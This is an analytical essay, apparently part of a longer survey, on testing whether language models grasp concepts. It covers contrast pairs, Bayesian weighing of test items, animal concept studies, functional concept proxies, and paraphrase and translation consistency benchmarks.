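Ancient astronomers called Venus Hesperus when it appeared in the evening sky and Phosphorus when it appeared in the morning sky. An astronomer who didn't know they were the same object could sensibly say that Hesperus was visible that night and deny that Phosphorus was. Swapping the names would change his answer, even though he could obviously think about Venus.

The philosopher Gottlob Frege explained such cases by distinguishing a name's reference, the object it stands for, from its sense, the way it presents that object. On this view "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" differ in meaning, so the astronomer's answers don't violate invariance. A case from Saul Kripke is harder to dismiss. Pierre grows up in France and comes to believe that "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbours, and denies that "London is pretty",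 without realising that this is the city he had heard about in France. The two sentences are ordinary translations of each other, and Pierre understands both.

A language model that gives different advice about paracetamol and acetaminophen, two names for one drug, may be in Pierre's position. It may have a good concept of the drug but lack the information that both names refer to it. Testers could tell it that they are the same drug and check whether it then gives the same advice for both.

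People's choices also change when no such fact is missing. In a study published in 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72%. When a second group was told that 400 people would die under that option, 78% chose the gamble. Some psychologists suspect that people take "200 will be saved" to mean "at least 200", in which case the descriptions aren't quite equivalent. But even if they are, nobody would conclude that the participants lacked the concept of death. People may simply feel differently about losing lives than about saving them.

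A changed answer is weaker evidence that a model lacks a concept when something else, such as a missing fact or an emphasis in the wording, explains the change just as well.

### Crossing meaning with form

Sentences that look alike usually mean similar things, so a system that tracks form will often seem to track meaning. Testers can separate the two by using sentence pairs that cover all four combinations of same or different meaning with similar or dissimilar form.

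Suppose a program judges whether two phrases mean the same by counting the words they share. It computes the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of different words that appear in both phrases divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

It outputs "same" if the overlap is above 0.5 and "different" otherwise. The table shows its outputs for four phrases compared with "flights from Oslo to Rome".

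| | Similar form (overlap 1.00) | Dissimilar form (overlap 0.18) |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | "flights to Rome from Oslo": answers "same", correct | "plane journeys starting in Oslo and ending in Rome": answers "different", wrong |
| Different meaning | "flights from Rome to Oslo": answers "same", wrong | "plane journeys starting in Rome and ending in Oslo": answers "different", correct |

The word counter gets two out of four, no better than a system that always answers "same". If the testers had used only light paraphrases and unrelated-looking phrases, it would have got full marks. They could also give credit only for getting all four right. The word counter would then score nothing, and random guessing would succeed one time in 16.

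"Flights from Oslo to Rome" and "flights from Rome to Oslo" are a contrast pair, two inputs that look almost alike but differ in meaning and so require different responses. In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built a dataset of 108,463 sentence pairs on this principle. They swapped words in sentences from Wikipedia and the question site Quora and kept the results that a language model rated as natural. To get more pairs with the same meaning, they translated Wikipedia sentences into German and back. Five people judged whether the sentences in each pair meant the same thing.

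The best systems of the time did badly on PAWS. BERT, a Google language model from 2018, correctly classified 90.5% of ordinary Quora pairs after training on similar ones, but only 33.5% of the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. About 31% of those PAWS pairs were true paraphrases, so always answering "same" would have scored nearly as well. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised BERT's score to 85%. The same addition raised the score of a much simpler model, which looked only at single words and neighbouring pairs of words, from 29% to 30%.

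All PAWS pairs have many words in common, so they leave out the two combinations with dissimilar form. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) argues that a proper test needs all four combinations of form and meaning. It tested sentence embeddings, which are single vectors that represent whole sentences. People usually reverse a sentence's meaning by adding or changing a word or two, so the reversals in its examples had an average word overlap of 0.72 with the original, compared with 0.06 for complete restatements. On these examples, embeddings appeared worse than useless at detecting reversals. But when word overlap was held constant, a reversal moved the embedding further than a restatement did in 29 of 36 comparisons. A test that compares only reversals that look similar to the original with paraphrases that look different can therefore make a system seem less sensitive to meaning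 than it is.

Performance also depends on the type of contrast. *ALEE* (2026) reports that embedding models detected negation more easily than swapped roles or antonyms, and that no model got every pair right, including the leading ones, Multilingual E5-instruct and LaBSE.

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, applied the four-part design to 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author". They compared the models' activations for each sentence with those for four variants:

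- same meaning and structure: "The attorney rescued the writer";
- same meaning, different structure: "The author was saved by the lawyer";
- different meaning, same structure: "The author saved the lawyer";
- different meaning and structure: "The attorney was rescued by the writer".

In all four models (BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B), the activations for the original sentence were closer to those for "The author saved the lawyer" than to those for the passive sentence with the same meaning. About 120 students instead rated the passive sentence as more similar to the original. But overall similarity is a crude measure. In a second experiment, Denning and colleagues found that some of BERT's attention heads, the parts that move information between words, reliably distinguished who did what to whom. The models were also small or old, and had no training beyond predicting words.

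Using all four combinations rules out the word counter but not every shortcut. A program that answered "same" whenever Oslo came before Rome would get three of the four phrases in the table right, failing only on "flights to Rome from Oslo". It would also fail on "flights to Oslo from Rome" if that phrase were added. As a similar precaution, Denning and colleagues used 12 sentence structures in their second experiment, so that no simple rule about word order and the word "by" would work for all of them.

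### How much one answer should count

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a result should change someone's opinion. Let C be the hypothesis that a model has a concept and S the hypothesis that it matches surface features. After the model passes a test item, the odds are

P(C | pass) / P(S | pass) = [P(C) / P(S)] × [P(pass | C) / P(pass | S)].

The last factor is the likelihood ratio. The numbers below are illustrative, based on the assumptions that C and S are equally likely at the start and that a model with the concept passes either kind of item 90% of the time.

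| | Pass rate of surface matching | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability of the concept after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase item | 80% | 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125 | 53% | 33% |
| Contrast item | 10% | 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 | 90% | 10% |

Passing the paraphrase item is very weak evidence that a model has the concept, because a model that only matched surface features would probably pass it too. It would take 19 such passes to equal one pass on a contrast item, even if the items were independent. They probably aren't, because a model that passes one rewording by relying on a function name will pass the next 18 the same way.

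Failing the paraphrase item is more informative than passing it. However, people's sensitivity to framing suggests that even a thinker with the concept may pass less than 90% of the time. If that rate were 80%, the same as for a system without the concept, the item would provide no evidence either way.

Training can make a contrast item almost worthless as evidence. If a system has practised on similar pairs and can now pass 85% of them without the concept, the likelihood ratio falls to 0.9 / 0.85 ≈ 1.06, and a pass raises the probability only from 50% to 51%. *PARAPHRASUS* (Michail, Clematide and Opitz, 2024) found signs of this in XLM-R, a multilingual model of the same type as BERT. After training on PAWS, XLM-R made errors on only 15.2% of the pairs in PAWS-X, a multilingual version of the test. But it also called 46.6% of another set of sentence pairs paraphrases, though people had rated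 them as no more than similar. Llama 3 8B, which had no such training, wrongly called only 12.9% of that second set paraphrases, but it got 44.7% of PAWS-X wrong, so XLM-R would have seemed much the better judge of meaning on PAWS-X alone.

The calculation also considers only hypotheses C and S. Block's machine would pass both kinds of item, so no result in the table is evidence against it. We can reject it because it is far too big to build.

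### Pigeons and photographs

Animal researchers have argued about similar evidence since the 1960s. In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland reported that they had taught pigeons to peck when a photograph contained a person. The people in the photographs differed in age, clothing and position, and some were partly hidden. The pigeons also responded correctly to photographs they hadn't seen before, and Herrnstein and Loveland concluded that the birds had a concept of a human being.

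The new photographs mattered because pigeons have excellent memories. Later experiments showed that they could learn an arbitrary division of 320 pictures, so success on familiar pictures is weak evidence of more than memory. Success on new pictures is unlikely to be explained by memory, but the birds might still be responding to colours or shapes that often accompany people. In 1988 Michael D'Amato and Paul Van Sant found that capuchin monkeys trained on a similar task tended to mistake pictures with reddish patches for pictures of people. A contrast pair for this task would be two photographs of the same street, one with a person in it and the other with a red coat on a hook.

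Researchers also disagreed about whether perfect sorting would be enough to show that an animal has a concept. The psychologist Stephen Lea argued in 1984 that an animal with a concept should treat its instances as belonging together, so that a lesson about some of them carries over to the rest. In a test published in 1988, William Vaughan divided 40 photographs of trees into two arbitrary sets and rewarded pigeons only for pecking at pictures in one set. He then repeatedly switched which set earned the reward. Eventually the birds needed to see only a few pictures after a switch to change their responses to the others. Nothing visible distinguished the two sets, so the birds must have learned which pictures went together. Whether this amounts to a concept depends on the account of concepts. The birds carried a lesson from one picture to another, but there is no sign that they could use the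 grouping for anything except finding food.

*Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) describes broader evidence from a grey parrot called Alex. Irene Pepperberg asked Alex in what respect two objects were the same or different, such as colour or shape, and he succeeded even with objects and colours that were new to the test. The question can change while the objects stay the same, so a fixed response to an object's appearance would not be enough. The philosophers Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels think such results justify attributing a small network of concepts. On their view, an animal has the concept of red only if it also has a contrasting concept, such as green, and two more, such as round and square, that it can combine with either colour.

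### Functional concept proxies

Boge proposes functional concept proxies as a middle case between having a concept and merely reacting to surface features. A proxy is something inside a system that plays the same causal roles as a concept in every task in some set, but not in every task outside it. The definition is deliberately undemanding, and Boge accepts that even an automatic door may have a proxy for the concept of a person, although its designers put it there. He thinks deep neural networks are special because they develop proxies by themselves.

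Boge's main example is an image generator that David Bau and colleagues studied in 2018. They identified units in the network that were active where it drew trees, and as they switched off more of these units, fewer trees appeared. So the units had some of the effects that a concept of a tree would have. But the network also put greyish-violet smudges in its pictures, and the researchers had to remove these by switching off the units that caused them. Boge argues that a network that treats smudges as much a part of a bedroom as the bed has learned correlations between pixel patterns, not what a bed is.

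This argument isn't conclusive. Some of the network's units may cause smudges by accident, without being meant to represent anything, just as a leaky pen leaves blots on an artist's pictures of bedrooms. Boge needs evidence that the smudges affect how the network uses its bed units in other tasks. He says that he is only urging caution, and that attributing concepts to networks might be much easier to defend with systems that handle several kinds of input.

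The definition is still useful for designing tests. A proxy does whatever the concept would do within its set of tasks, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1, however many of those tasks a model passes. Testers can distinguish them only with tasks outside the set, and they rarely know in advance where the set ends. An isolated mistake there proves little, so testers need to look, as Boge does, for missing or misplaced connections to other concepts. For example, a model might correctly sort all the phrases about Oslo and Rome, including the contrast pairs, but then tell a passenger flying from Oslo to Rome to check in at the airport in Rome. If it kept making such mistakes, it would probably have only a proxy for "from" that works for comparing phrases but has no connection to where a journey begins.

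## Tests by paraphrase

A paraphrase test asks a model the same question in several wordings and checks whether the answers agree. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, defines paraphrases as units of language that have the same meaning but may differ in words and structure. One of his examples pairs "Avoid procrastination" with "Stop postponing what you seek to do", which have no words in common.

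*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel, an early test of this kind with 328 paraphrases covering 38 relations. Models had to fill the gap in sentences that stated facts from the database Wikidata. According to *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023), the consistency test used only facts with one right answer and had the models choose from a fixed list. All the models Elazar and colleagues tested were of BERT's generation and had poor consistency, though it varied a lot between relations.

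*Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) uses the same method, and gives "[X] was born in [Y]" and "[X] is originally from [Y]" as an example of two equivalent patterns. But a woman born in London while her mother was visiting from Lagos is originally from Lagos. A model that completed the first sentence with "London" and the second with "Lagos" would be correct, but would still score lower on consistency. When a paraphrase changes the meaning of a question in this way, the problem is called meaning drift.

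### How to build the test

Faghih and colleagues took several precautions against meaning drift. They built their test in six steps:

1. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote each question several times. Each time it followed a tip, such as reordering the clauses, or adopted a tone, such as formal or casual.
2. A filter removed near-copies. It divided the number of words two versions shared by the length of the shorter one, and discarded any paraphrase that scored 0.8 or more.
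3. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each remaining paraphrase asked for exactly the same information as the original.
4. A separate model estimated whether each version followed from the other, and the researchers dropped the pair if either estimate fell below 0.75.
5. Five people checked about 1,250 pairs. They agreed with the automatic checks on 92.4% of the pairs from one set of questions and on 94.6% to 98.0% from the other three.
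6. When the tested models answered, the software always chose the most probable next token.

The fourth step has to work in both directions because a vaguer sentence follows from a more precise one. "My chihuahua is sick" entails "My dog is sick", but not the reverse. Wahle points out that these two sentences are often interchangeable in practice, since "my" makes it clear which animal the speaker means, but that replacing "chihuahuas" with "dogs" in a sentence about disliking chihuahuas changes the meaning, since the speaker may love other dogs.

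If a model always chooses the most probable token, known as deterministic decoding, random sampling can't explain why its answer changed after a paraphrase. But this method also hides how close the decision was. If the model gives one answer a probability of 51% and another 49%, a trivial rewording can reverse which is more probable.

Repeated runs avoid this problem. *JudgeSense* (2026) uses them to test language models, including Anthropic's Haiku, as judges of other texts. Let pₖ be the probability that a model gives verdict k under one wording, and qₖ the probability under another. Two runs with the same wording agree with probability Σpₖ² or Σqₖ², and two runs with different wordings agree with probability Σpₖqₖ. The cost of rewording is the rate of agreement between different wordings minus the average rate of agreement within each wording:

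Σpₖqₖ − ½(Σpₖ² + Σqₖ²) = −½Σ(pₖ − qₖ)².

Suppose a judge says "yes" 90% of the time under one wording and 60% under another. Two runs with the first wording agree 82% of the time and two runs with the second agree 52% of the time, an average of 67%. Two runs with different wordings agree 58% of the time. Rewording therefore lowers agreement by nine percentage points, and the remaining disagreement is noise. *JudgeSense* found that rewording lowered agreement by more than noise alone would on all four of its tasks.

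### Steady averages and changing answers

Faghih and colleagues drew their questions from four existing tests: 1,129 from SimpleQA (short questions about obscure facts), 511 from TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions), 989 from GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems) and 152 from MATH-500 (harder mathematics). The 13 models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen-2.5 7B and six sizes of Qwen-3. Answers to the factual questions could be marked correct, incorrect or "not attempted".

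They report several measures besides ordinary accuracy:

- The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the answer to the original wording gets a different label from the majority of the answers to the paraphrases.
- The flip rate is the share of originally correct answers for which the majority is not correct. They also report the reverse, the share of failures that the majority corrects.
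- The rate of conflicting sets is the share of questions whose paraphrases receive at least two different labels.
- Best-case accuracy is the share of questions that the model gets right in at least one wording.
- All-correct accuracy is the share that it gets right in every wording.

An invented example with five questions shows how these measures can come apart.

| Question | Original | Paraphrase A | Paraphrase B | Paraphrase C | Paraphrase D | Majority |
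|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right | right | right |
| 2 | right | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
| 3 | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | right |
| 4 | right | right | right | right | wrong | right |
| 5 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Accuracy is 60% (3/5) on the original wordings, 56% (14/25) across all answers, and 60% by majority vote. Wording affects the answers more than these averages show, because the model's gain on question 3 offsets its loss on question 2. The majority disagrees with the original answer on both questions, a mismatch rate of 40%. Questions 2, 3 and 4 have conflicting sets, a rate of 60%. Best-case accuracy is 80% and all-correct accuracy is 20%.

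The real models behaved in much the same way. Average accuracy usually moved by 0 to 5 points, and never by more than 7.3. Yet mismatch rates reached 23%, and up to 47% of the sets contained conflicting answers. GPT-4.1 did better than that, but its results still depended on the wording:

| GPT-4.1 | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original wording | 38.3% | 76.3% | 94.0% | 94.4% |
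| Average accuracy, all wordings | 37.4% | 73.7% | 89.7% | 90.5% |
| Mismatch rate | 13.9% | 9.1% | 3.1% | 4.9% |
| Conflicting sets | 29.7% | 21.0% | 15.1% | 7.7% |
| Best-case accuracy | 49.2% | 85.7% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| All-correct accuracy | 25.0% | 58.5% | 70.0% or 87.2% | 84.6% or 88.1% |

Faghih and colleagues give two different all-correct figures for each mathematics test without explaining the difference, so the figures for factual questions are safer to use.

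On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 answered about 398 of 1,040 questions correctly in their original wording. The majority vote was wrong on about 45 of these and right on about 46 others, so accuracy rose by a tenth of a percentage point even though the result changed on about 90 questions.

A label can change between wordings even when the model never gives a right answer. Qwen-3 1.7B had conflicting sets for 47% of the SimpleQA questions, but it got only 2.4% of them right in any wording. Nearly all of its conflicts were therefore between giving a wrong answer and declining to answer. These conflicts show how readily the model guesses under each wording, but they provide almost no evidence about its concepts.

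### What a changed answer means

When a model answers a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another, it may lack the concept and be responding to a particular phrase. It may instead have the concept but not always apply it or recall the relevant fact. The paraphrase may also have changed the meaning of the question.

Part of the drop in accuracy on GSM8K is probably due to paraphrases that changed the problem's meaning. Average accuracy fell by 3.3 to 6.4 points in all 13 models, weak and strong. This is the set where human annotators disagreed with the automatic checks on 7.6% of the pairs. If those paraphrases did change the problem, even a perfect solver would have lost several points.

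Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis using only paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted. GPT-4.1's mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 2.7% to 1.4%. Llama 3 8B's fell only from 13.7% to 13.1%, and the smallest Qwen-3 model's rose slightly. They conclude that their findings don't depend on how strict the filter is. That is right for the weak models, but bad paraphrases may account for a third to a half of the strongest models' mismatches on this test.

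Bad paraphrases especially affect all-correct accuracy, because a single one can spoil a whole set. If 7.6% of paraphrases were bad and scattered at random, about 47% of sets with eight paraphrases would contain at least one bad one (1 − 0.924⁸). The actual effect must be smaller, since GPT-4.1 got at least 70% of the GSM8K sets entirely right.

Paraphrasing also often changes the meaning of opinion questions. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) excluded 19 of 108 pairs of survey questions from its main scores because the paraphrase changed the scope or strength of the original, for example by replacing "citizens" with "everyone" or "should" with "necessary".

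Changes of layout avoid the problem, because moving a colon or adding a space can't change a question's meaning. In a study published in 2024, Melanie Sclar and colleagues gave openly available models a few solved examples followed by a new problem, and varied only the formatting. Faghih and colleagues cite accuracy differences of up to 76 percentage points from such changes. According to *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Sclar and colleagues concluded that results from a single format can misrepresent how good a model is.

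Larger models of that period weren't necessarily steadier. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers in 2024 found that the standard deviation of Llama 2's scores across prompts rose slightly, from 0.133 for the chat model with 7 billion weights to 0.156 for the one with 70 billion. The larger model's best and worst prompts were 45 points apart. Reformatting a prompt doesn't change its meaning, so models whose scores swung with formatting either lacked some of the concepts involved or used them very unreliably.

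Faghih and colleagues favour unreliable retrieval as the explanation, noting that paraphrasing a question often turns a wrong answer into a right one, as well as the reverse. A model that had simply memorised the published wording of a test should do worse on paraphrases and rarely better, so this is good evidence that memorisation alone doesn't explain the results. It is weaker evidence against surface matching in general, since a paraphrase may contain a helpful phrase that the original lacked.

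Which explanation is more plausible depends partly on the question. A person asked who won a minor scientific prize may remember the name on hearing "laureate" but not on hearing "winner", and the name is only part of a conception. Failures on school arithmetic are more serious. A model that solves a problem worded with "half as many" but not the same problem worded with "50% fewer" has trouble with the relation that the problem tests.

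Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, described a queue through statements about adjacent people, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and asked language models whether the person at one end was in front of the person at the other. In the paraphrased version, some statements took the converse form, "Bob is behind Amy". Rewording a statement this way leaves very little room for its meaning to change.

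Shuffling the statements changed the accuracy of the GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Putting all of them in the converse form lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by another 9.1 points and that of GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning, by another 11.2. When the descriptions used "left" and "right" instead, GPT-4.1 answered "yes" to 78% of the original questions, although "yes" was correct for only half. Occasional forgetting would not produce such a strong bias towards one answer for one pair of words, so part of GPT-4.1's performance seems to depend on the words themselves.

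Jiang and Zhai also tried to train the inconsistency out of Qwen3.5-9B. After supervised training on other relations, the model answered every question about those relations correctly. But on "in front of" and "behind", which were not in the training, its answers to the two versions agreed in 57% to 58% of cases, almost the same as before. A model can therefore score perfectly on the wordings it was trained on while learning almost nothing general about order. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct and consistent answers raised agreement on the same untrained words from 57% to 73%.

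### Why best-case accuracy is too generous

Faghih and colleagues' argument that lucky guesses are rare would justify best-case accuracy if models guessed at random, but they rarely do. A model that knows only the decade of an event has about a one in ten chance of naming the right year. If it has probability p of guessing correctly in each wording, and the guesses are independent, its chance of at least one success in k wordings is

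1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

This is 61% with p = 0.1 and nine wordings, and 17% with p = 0.02. Guesses for similar wordings aren't independent, so the true figures would be lower, but they would still rise with each added paraphrase.

All-correct accuracy has the opposite bias. A model that answers each wording correctly 95% of the time would get all nine right only 0.95⁹ ≈ 63% of the time if its errors were independent. The gap between the two measures depends on the number of paraphrases as well as the model.

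A fairer test would also ask the original question nine times, sampling the answers with some randomness, and count how often at least one was right. Only the extra successes from paraphrasing would be evidence that wording matters. Faghih and colleagues acknowledge that repeated sampling measures something different, but they don't make this comparison.

They tried to recover the hidden knowledge by telling models to paraphrase a SimpleQA question themselves before answering. Six of seven models gave more correct answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined to answer much less often. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%, so its improvement looks more like extra guessing than recovered knowledge. GPT-4.1's smaller gain, from 39.4% to 41.8%, is more convincing because its wrong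 answers hardly increased.

### Newer models and models that reason

The newest models in this study came out in spring 2025 and are no longer the strongest. More recent results suggest that models become less sensitive to wording as they improve, and on many tasks even less so when they reason before answering. Some sensitivity remains, and reasoning helps much less with obscure facts.

The Qwen-3 family shows both effects, since Faghih and colleagues tested it in several sizes and with reasoning on and off. These are the mismatch rates:

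| | Smallest model (0.6B) | Largest model (32B) | Largest model, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 9.1% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 21.9% | 13.7% | 9.5% |
| GSM8K | 17.7% | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| MATH-500 | 23.3% | 6.2% | 2.1% |

SimpleQA is the exception. The smallest model seems steady there because it declined to answer 90% of the questions. Reasoning can help a model work out a sum, but if the model never learned who won a prize, reasoning can only change whether it guesses a name.

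Jiang and Zhai found a much larger effect of reasoning in GPT-5.4, a model from 2026. On queues of 4 to 1,024 people, its answers to the two versions agreed 79.2% of the time without reasoning, 96.0% with a little and 99.4% with a lot. In a separate test with 2,048 people, its answers agreed only 67% of the time even with extensive reasoning. It got 94% of the original questions right and 65% of the paraphrases. That test also presented the information differently, so the extra length may not be the only cause of the lower agreement.

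The model may have achieved even the near-perfect scores without reconstructing the order of the queue. The question was always about the people at the two ends, so a single statement about one of them was enough to answer it.

High agreement can also come from a model's preference for one answer. On the longest queues, GPT-5.4's answers to the originals and paraphrases agreed 82.5% of the time with only a little reasoning, more than with a lot of reasoning. But it got only 64.5% of the originals and 53.0% of the paraphrases right. After correcting for its preference, Jiang and Zhai found almost no agreement beyond chance.

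Reasoning doesn't protect models against every change in form. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.4 was about equally accurate on clean text with and without reasoning. Typing errors lowered its accuracy by an average of 14.7 points with reasoning, and by less without it. However, typing errors aren't paraphrases, and some may destroy information.

The measured benefit of reasoning depends on how the prompt is worded. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) compared how much 29 models gained from writing out their reasoning. Rewording the request for an answer without reasoning changed which of two models gained more in 13.2% of comparisons on GSM8K and 9.3% on MATH-500.

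Harder paraphrases produce more failures. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained small models to write paraphrases that make other models answer incorrectly, and tested these paraphrases on factual questions that each target model had already answered correctly. One paraphrase per question made GPT-5 fail on 4.5% to 9.9% of these questions, depending on the test and the paraphrasing model. Seven other models, from Qwen2.5-3B to DeepSeek-R1, failed on 21% to 55%. Although DeepSeek-R1 reasons before it answers, it did worse than the older DeepSeek-V3 on one set of questions and better on another.

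This method may produce extra meaning drift. The training rewarded a paraphrase if a model answered it wrongly and a judge, DeepSeek-V3, accepted it as equivalent, so it also rewarded changes of meaning that the judge missed. But GPT-5 answered at least 90% of the paraphrases correctly, so most must have kept enough of the original meaning. Drift is therefore unlikely to explain why the other models failed more than twice as often.

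Some current models show no reliable change when questions are paraphrased. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models whether to attend first to a person or animal in little danger or to an object about to be damaged, such as a dog in a raincoat and a watercolour in the rain. Gemini 3.8 Flash paraphrased the 285 questions, and two other models both approved 262 of the paraphrases. Kimi K3 put the person or animal first in 16.7% of its answers to the originals and 15.7% of its answers to the paraphrases. The changes for DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.3 Flash and Jev 1.13 were also small enough to be due to chance.

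However, these are overall rates, which were steady in the older models too. Gains and losses on individual questions could have cancelled out. Such changes would also be hard to detect here, because Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.3 Flash each switched between the two choices on more than a third of the questions when given the same wording four times. Jev's data are consistent with anything from a fall of 22 points to a rise of almost 10.

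Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, tested SlideChat, Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and a text-only Qwen3 on multiple-choice questions about microscope slides of tissue. Paraphrasing had no detectable effect on accuracy, but it changed 8% to 23% of the answers.

SlideChat gave the most consistent answers of the four, but its consistency can't have come from careful analysis of the tissue. In another experiment it answered 74.8% of the questions correctly with the slide and 74.4% without it. The language model inside SlideChat got only 43.5% right without slides, so SlideChat had apparently learned from its training examples which answers such questions tend to have.

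## Tests by translation

A translation test puts the same question to a model in two or more languages. It is usually harder than a paraphrase test, because a system that matches surface features has fewer familiar words to match. The paraphrase "flights to Rome from Oslo" contains the same words as "flights from Oslo to Rome". The French "vols d'Oslo à Rome" shares only the city names, and a Japanese version shares no words, because even the names are in another script.

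But a model may have memorised which words translate each other. Its training text probably included bilingual dictionaries, subtitles and websites in several languages. If it learned from these that "vols" means "flights", the French phrase is just another paraphrase. A word-counting program with a French dictionary would correctly match "vols d'Oslo à Rome" with "flights from Oslo to Rome", but it would also match the English phrase with "vols de Rome à Oslo". Translation tests therefore need contrast pairs as much as paraphrase tests do.

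In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran a contrast test in eight languages. They took 500 facts from Wikidata and made four false versions of each by replacing one of the two things the fact connects with either a random or a related alternative. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the statements in English, five other European languages, Korean and Japanese. Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo, Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 14B and Gemini 2.5 Flash itself then judged whether each statement was true.

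Llama accepted 85.4% of the true statements in German and 88.4% in Korean, so a test with only true statements would have suggested that it performed equally well in both. But when the subject of a statement had been swapped for a related one, Llama rejected 55.6% of the false statements in German and only 29.4% in Korean. It was 41 percentage points more likely to accept a true statement than one of these false ones in German, but only 18 points more likely in Korean. Qwen3 14B tended to reject Korean statements whether they were true or false. It accepted just 21.6% of the true ones, so its frequent rejection of false ones is weak evidence that it could tell them apart. Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support Korean, so its results may be typical only of languages that a model has learned badly.

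Someone who knows what a capital is should find an absurd capital easier to reject than a plausible one. Yet in 59 of 80 comparisons, the models did at least as well on the related replacements as on the random ones. Park and colleagues suspect that the models rely on how familiar a combination is instead of checking the fact. Alternatively, the random replacements may often have been too obscure for the models to judge.

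### Matching languages by structure alone

A system can learn to translate words without ever seeing a translation. In 2018 Alexis Conneau, Guillaume Lample and colleagues at Facebook published a method that needs only separate collections of text in the two languages. For English and Spanish it works as follows:

1. Each word gets a vector that depends on the words that tend to occur near it. The English and Spanish vectors come from separate training runs.
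2. One small network looks for a rotation that makes the English vectors, as a group, look like the Spanish ones. A second network tries to tell the two groups apart, and the first adjusts the rotation to make this harder.
3. The words that now lie closest together serve as a provisional dictionary, from which the method computes a better rotation.

If the columns of X and Y hold the vectors of the paired English and Spanish words, the last step finds the matrix W that minimises

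‖WX − Y‖, subject to WᵀW = I.

The condition on W lets it rotate or reflect the vectors but not stretch them, so the distances between English words stay the same. The method can therefore work only if the word vectors in the two languages are already arranged in similar ways.

The method's first choice of Spanish word was correct for about 82% of the English test words, compared with about 33% for Chinese. Later that year Søgaard, Sebastian Ruder and Ivan Vulić found that the method failed almost completely between English and either Finnish or Estonian.

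Matching structure can thus be enough to translate many single words, at least between similar languages. A model can translate a word correctly without having memorised the pair or connected either word to the world. If concepts depend on inferential role, such a match is some evidence of a shared concept, because words with similar roles should have similar patterns of use. The evidence is weak, though, because opposites such as "hot" and "cold" also occur in similar contexts. A system could find the right area of meaning without learning which conclusions a word supports.

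### Words and facts without counterparts

Some words have no exact equivalent in another language. English speakers use "cut" for both bread and paper, but Dutch speakers use "snijden" for cutting bread with a knife and "knippen" for cutting paper with scissors. In a 2008 study, Asifa Majid, James Boster and Melissa Bowerman compared how speakers of 28 languages described 61 video clips of people cutting, breaking and tearing things. The distinctions were similar across languages, but the number of categories and their boundaries varied.

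Dutch uses different verbs for cutting with scissors and cutting with a knife, so anyone who translates "Did she cut the paper?" into Dutch has to choose between them. If she used scissors, a model could correctly answer "yes" to the English question and "no" to a Dutch one with "snijden", the verb for knives, because the two questions have different meanings. English speakers can have the concept of cutting with scissors without a separate verb for it, since they can build it from concepts they have. Testers can check for mismatched questions by asking bilingual people whether both versions should always get the same answer.

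Some facts, such as those about a local politician or a village festival, may also have been written down in only one language. A person who reads only Italian is unlikely to know where an Argentine legal scholar took his degree, but that doesn't mean the person lacks the concept of a degree. A multilingual model has usually learned from text in both languages, so it might be able to answer in Italian using what it learned in Spanish. If it can't, it has failed to transfer a fact between languages, which is different from not understanding the question.

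### Consistency and accuracy

Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of questions correctly in one language and 60% in another. The share it answers correctly in both languages could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, and would be 48% if success in one language were independent of success in the other. In general, if the two accuracies are a and b, the share is between a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of a and b, and under independence it is a × b.

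| | Right in both | Right in one only | Wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest overlap | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Independent | 48% | 44% | 8% |
| Least overlap | 40% | 60% | 0% |

Consistency also includes cases where the model makes the same mistake twice. This model could give matching answers to between 40% and 80% of the questions, depending on the amount of overlap.

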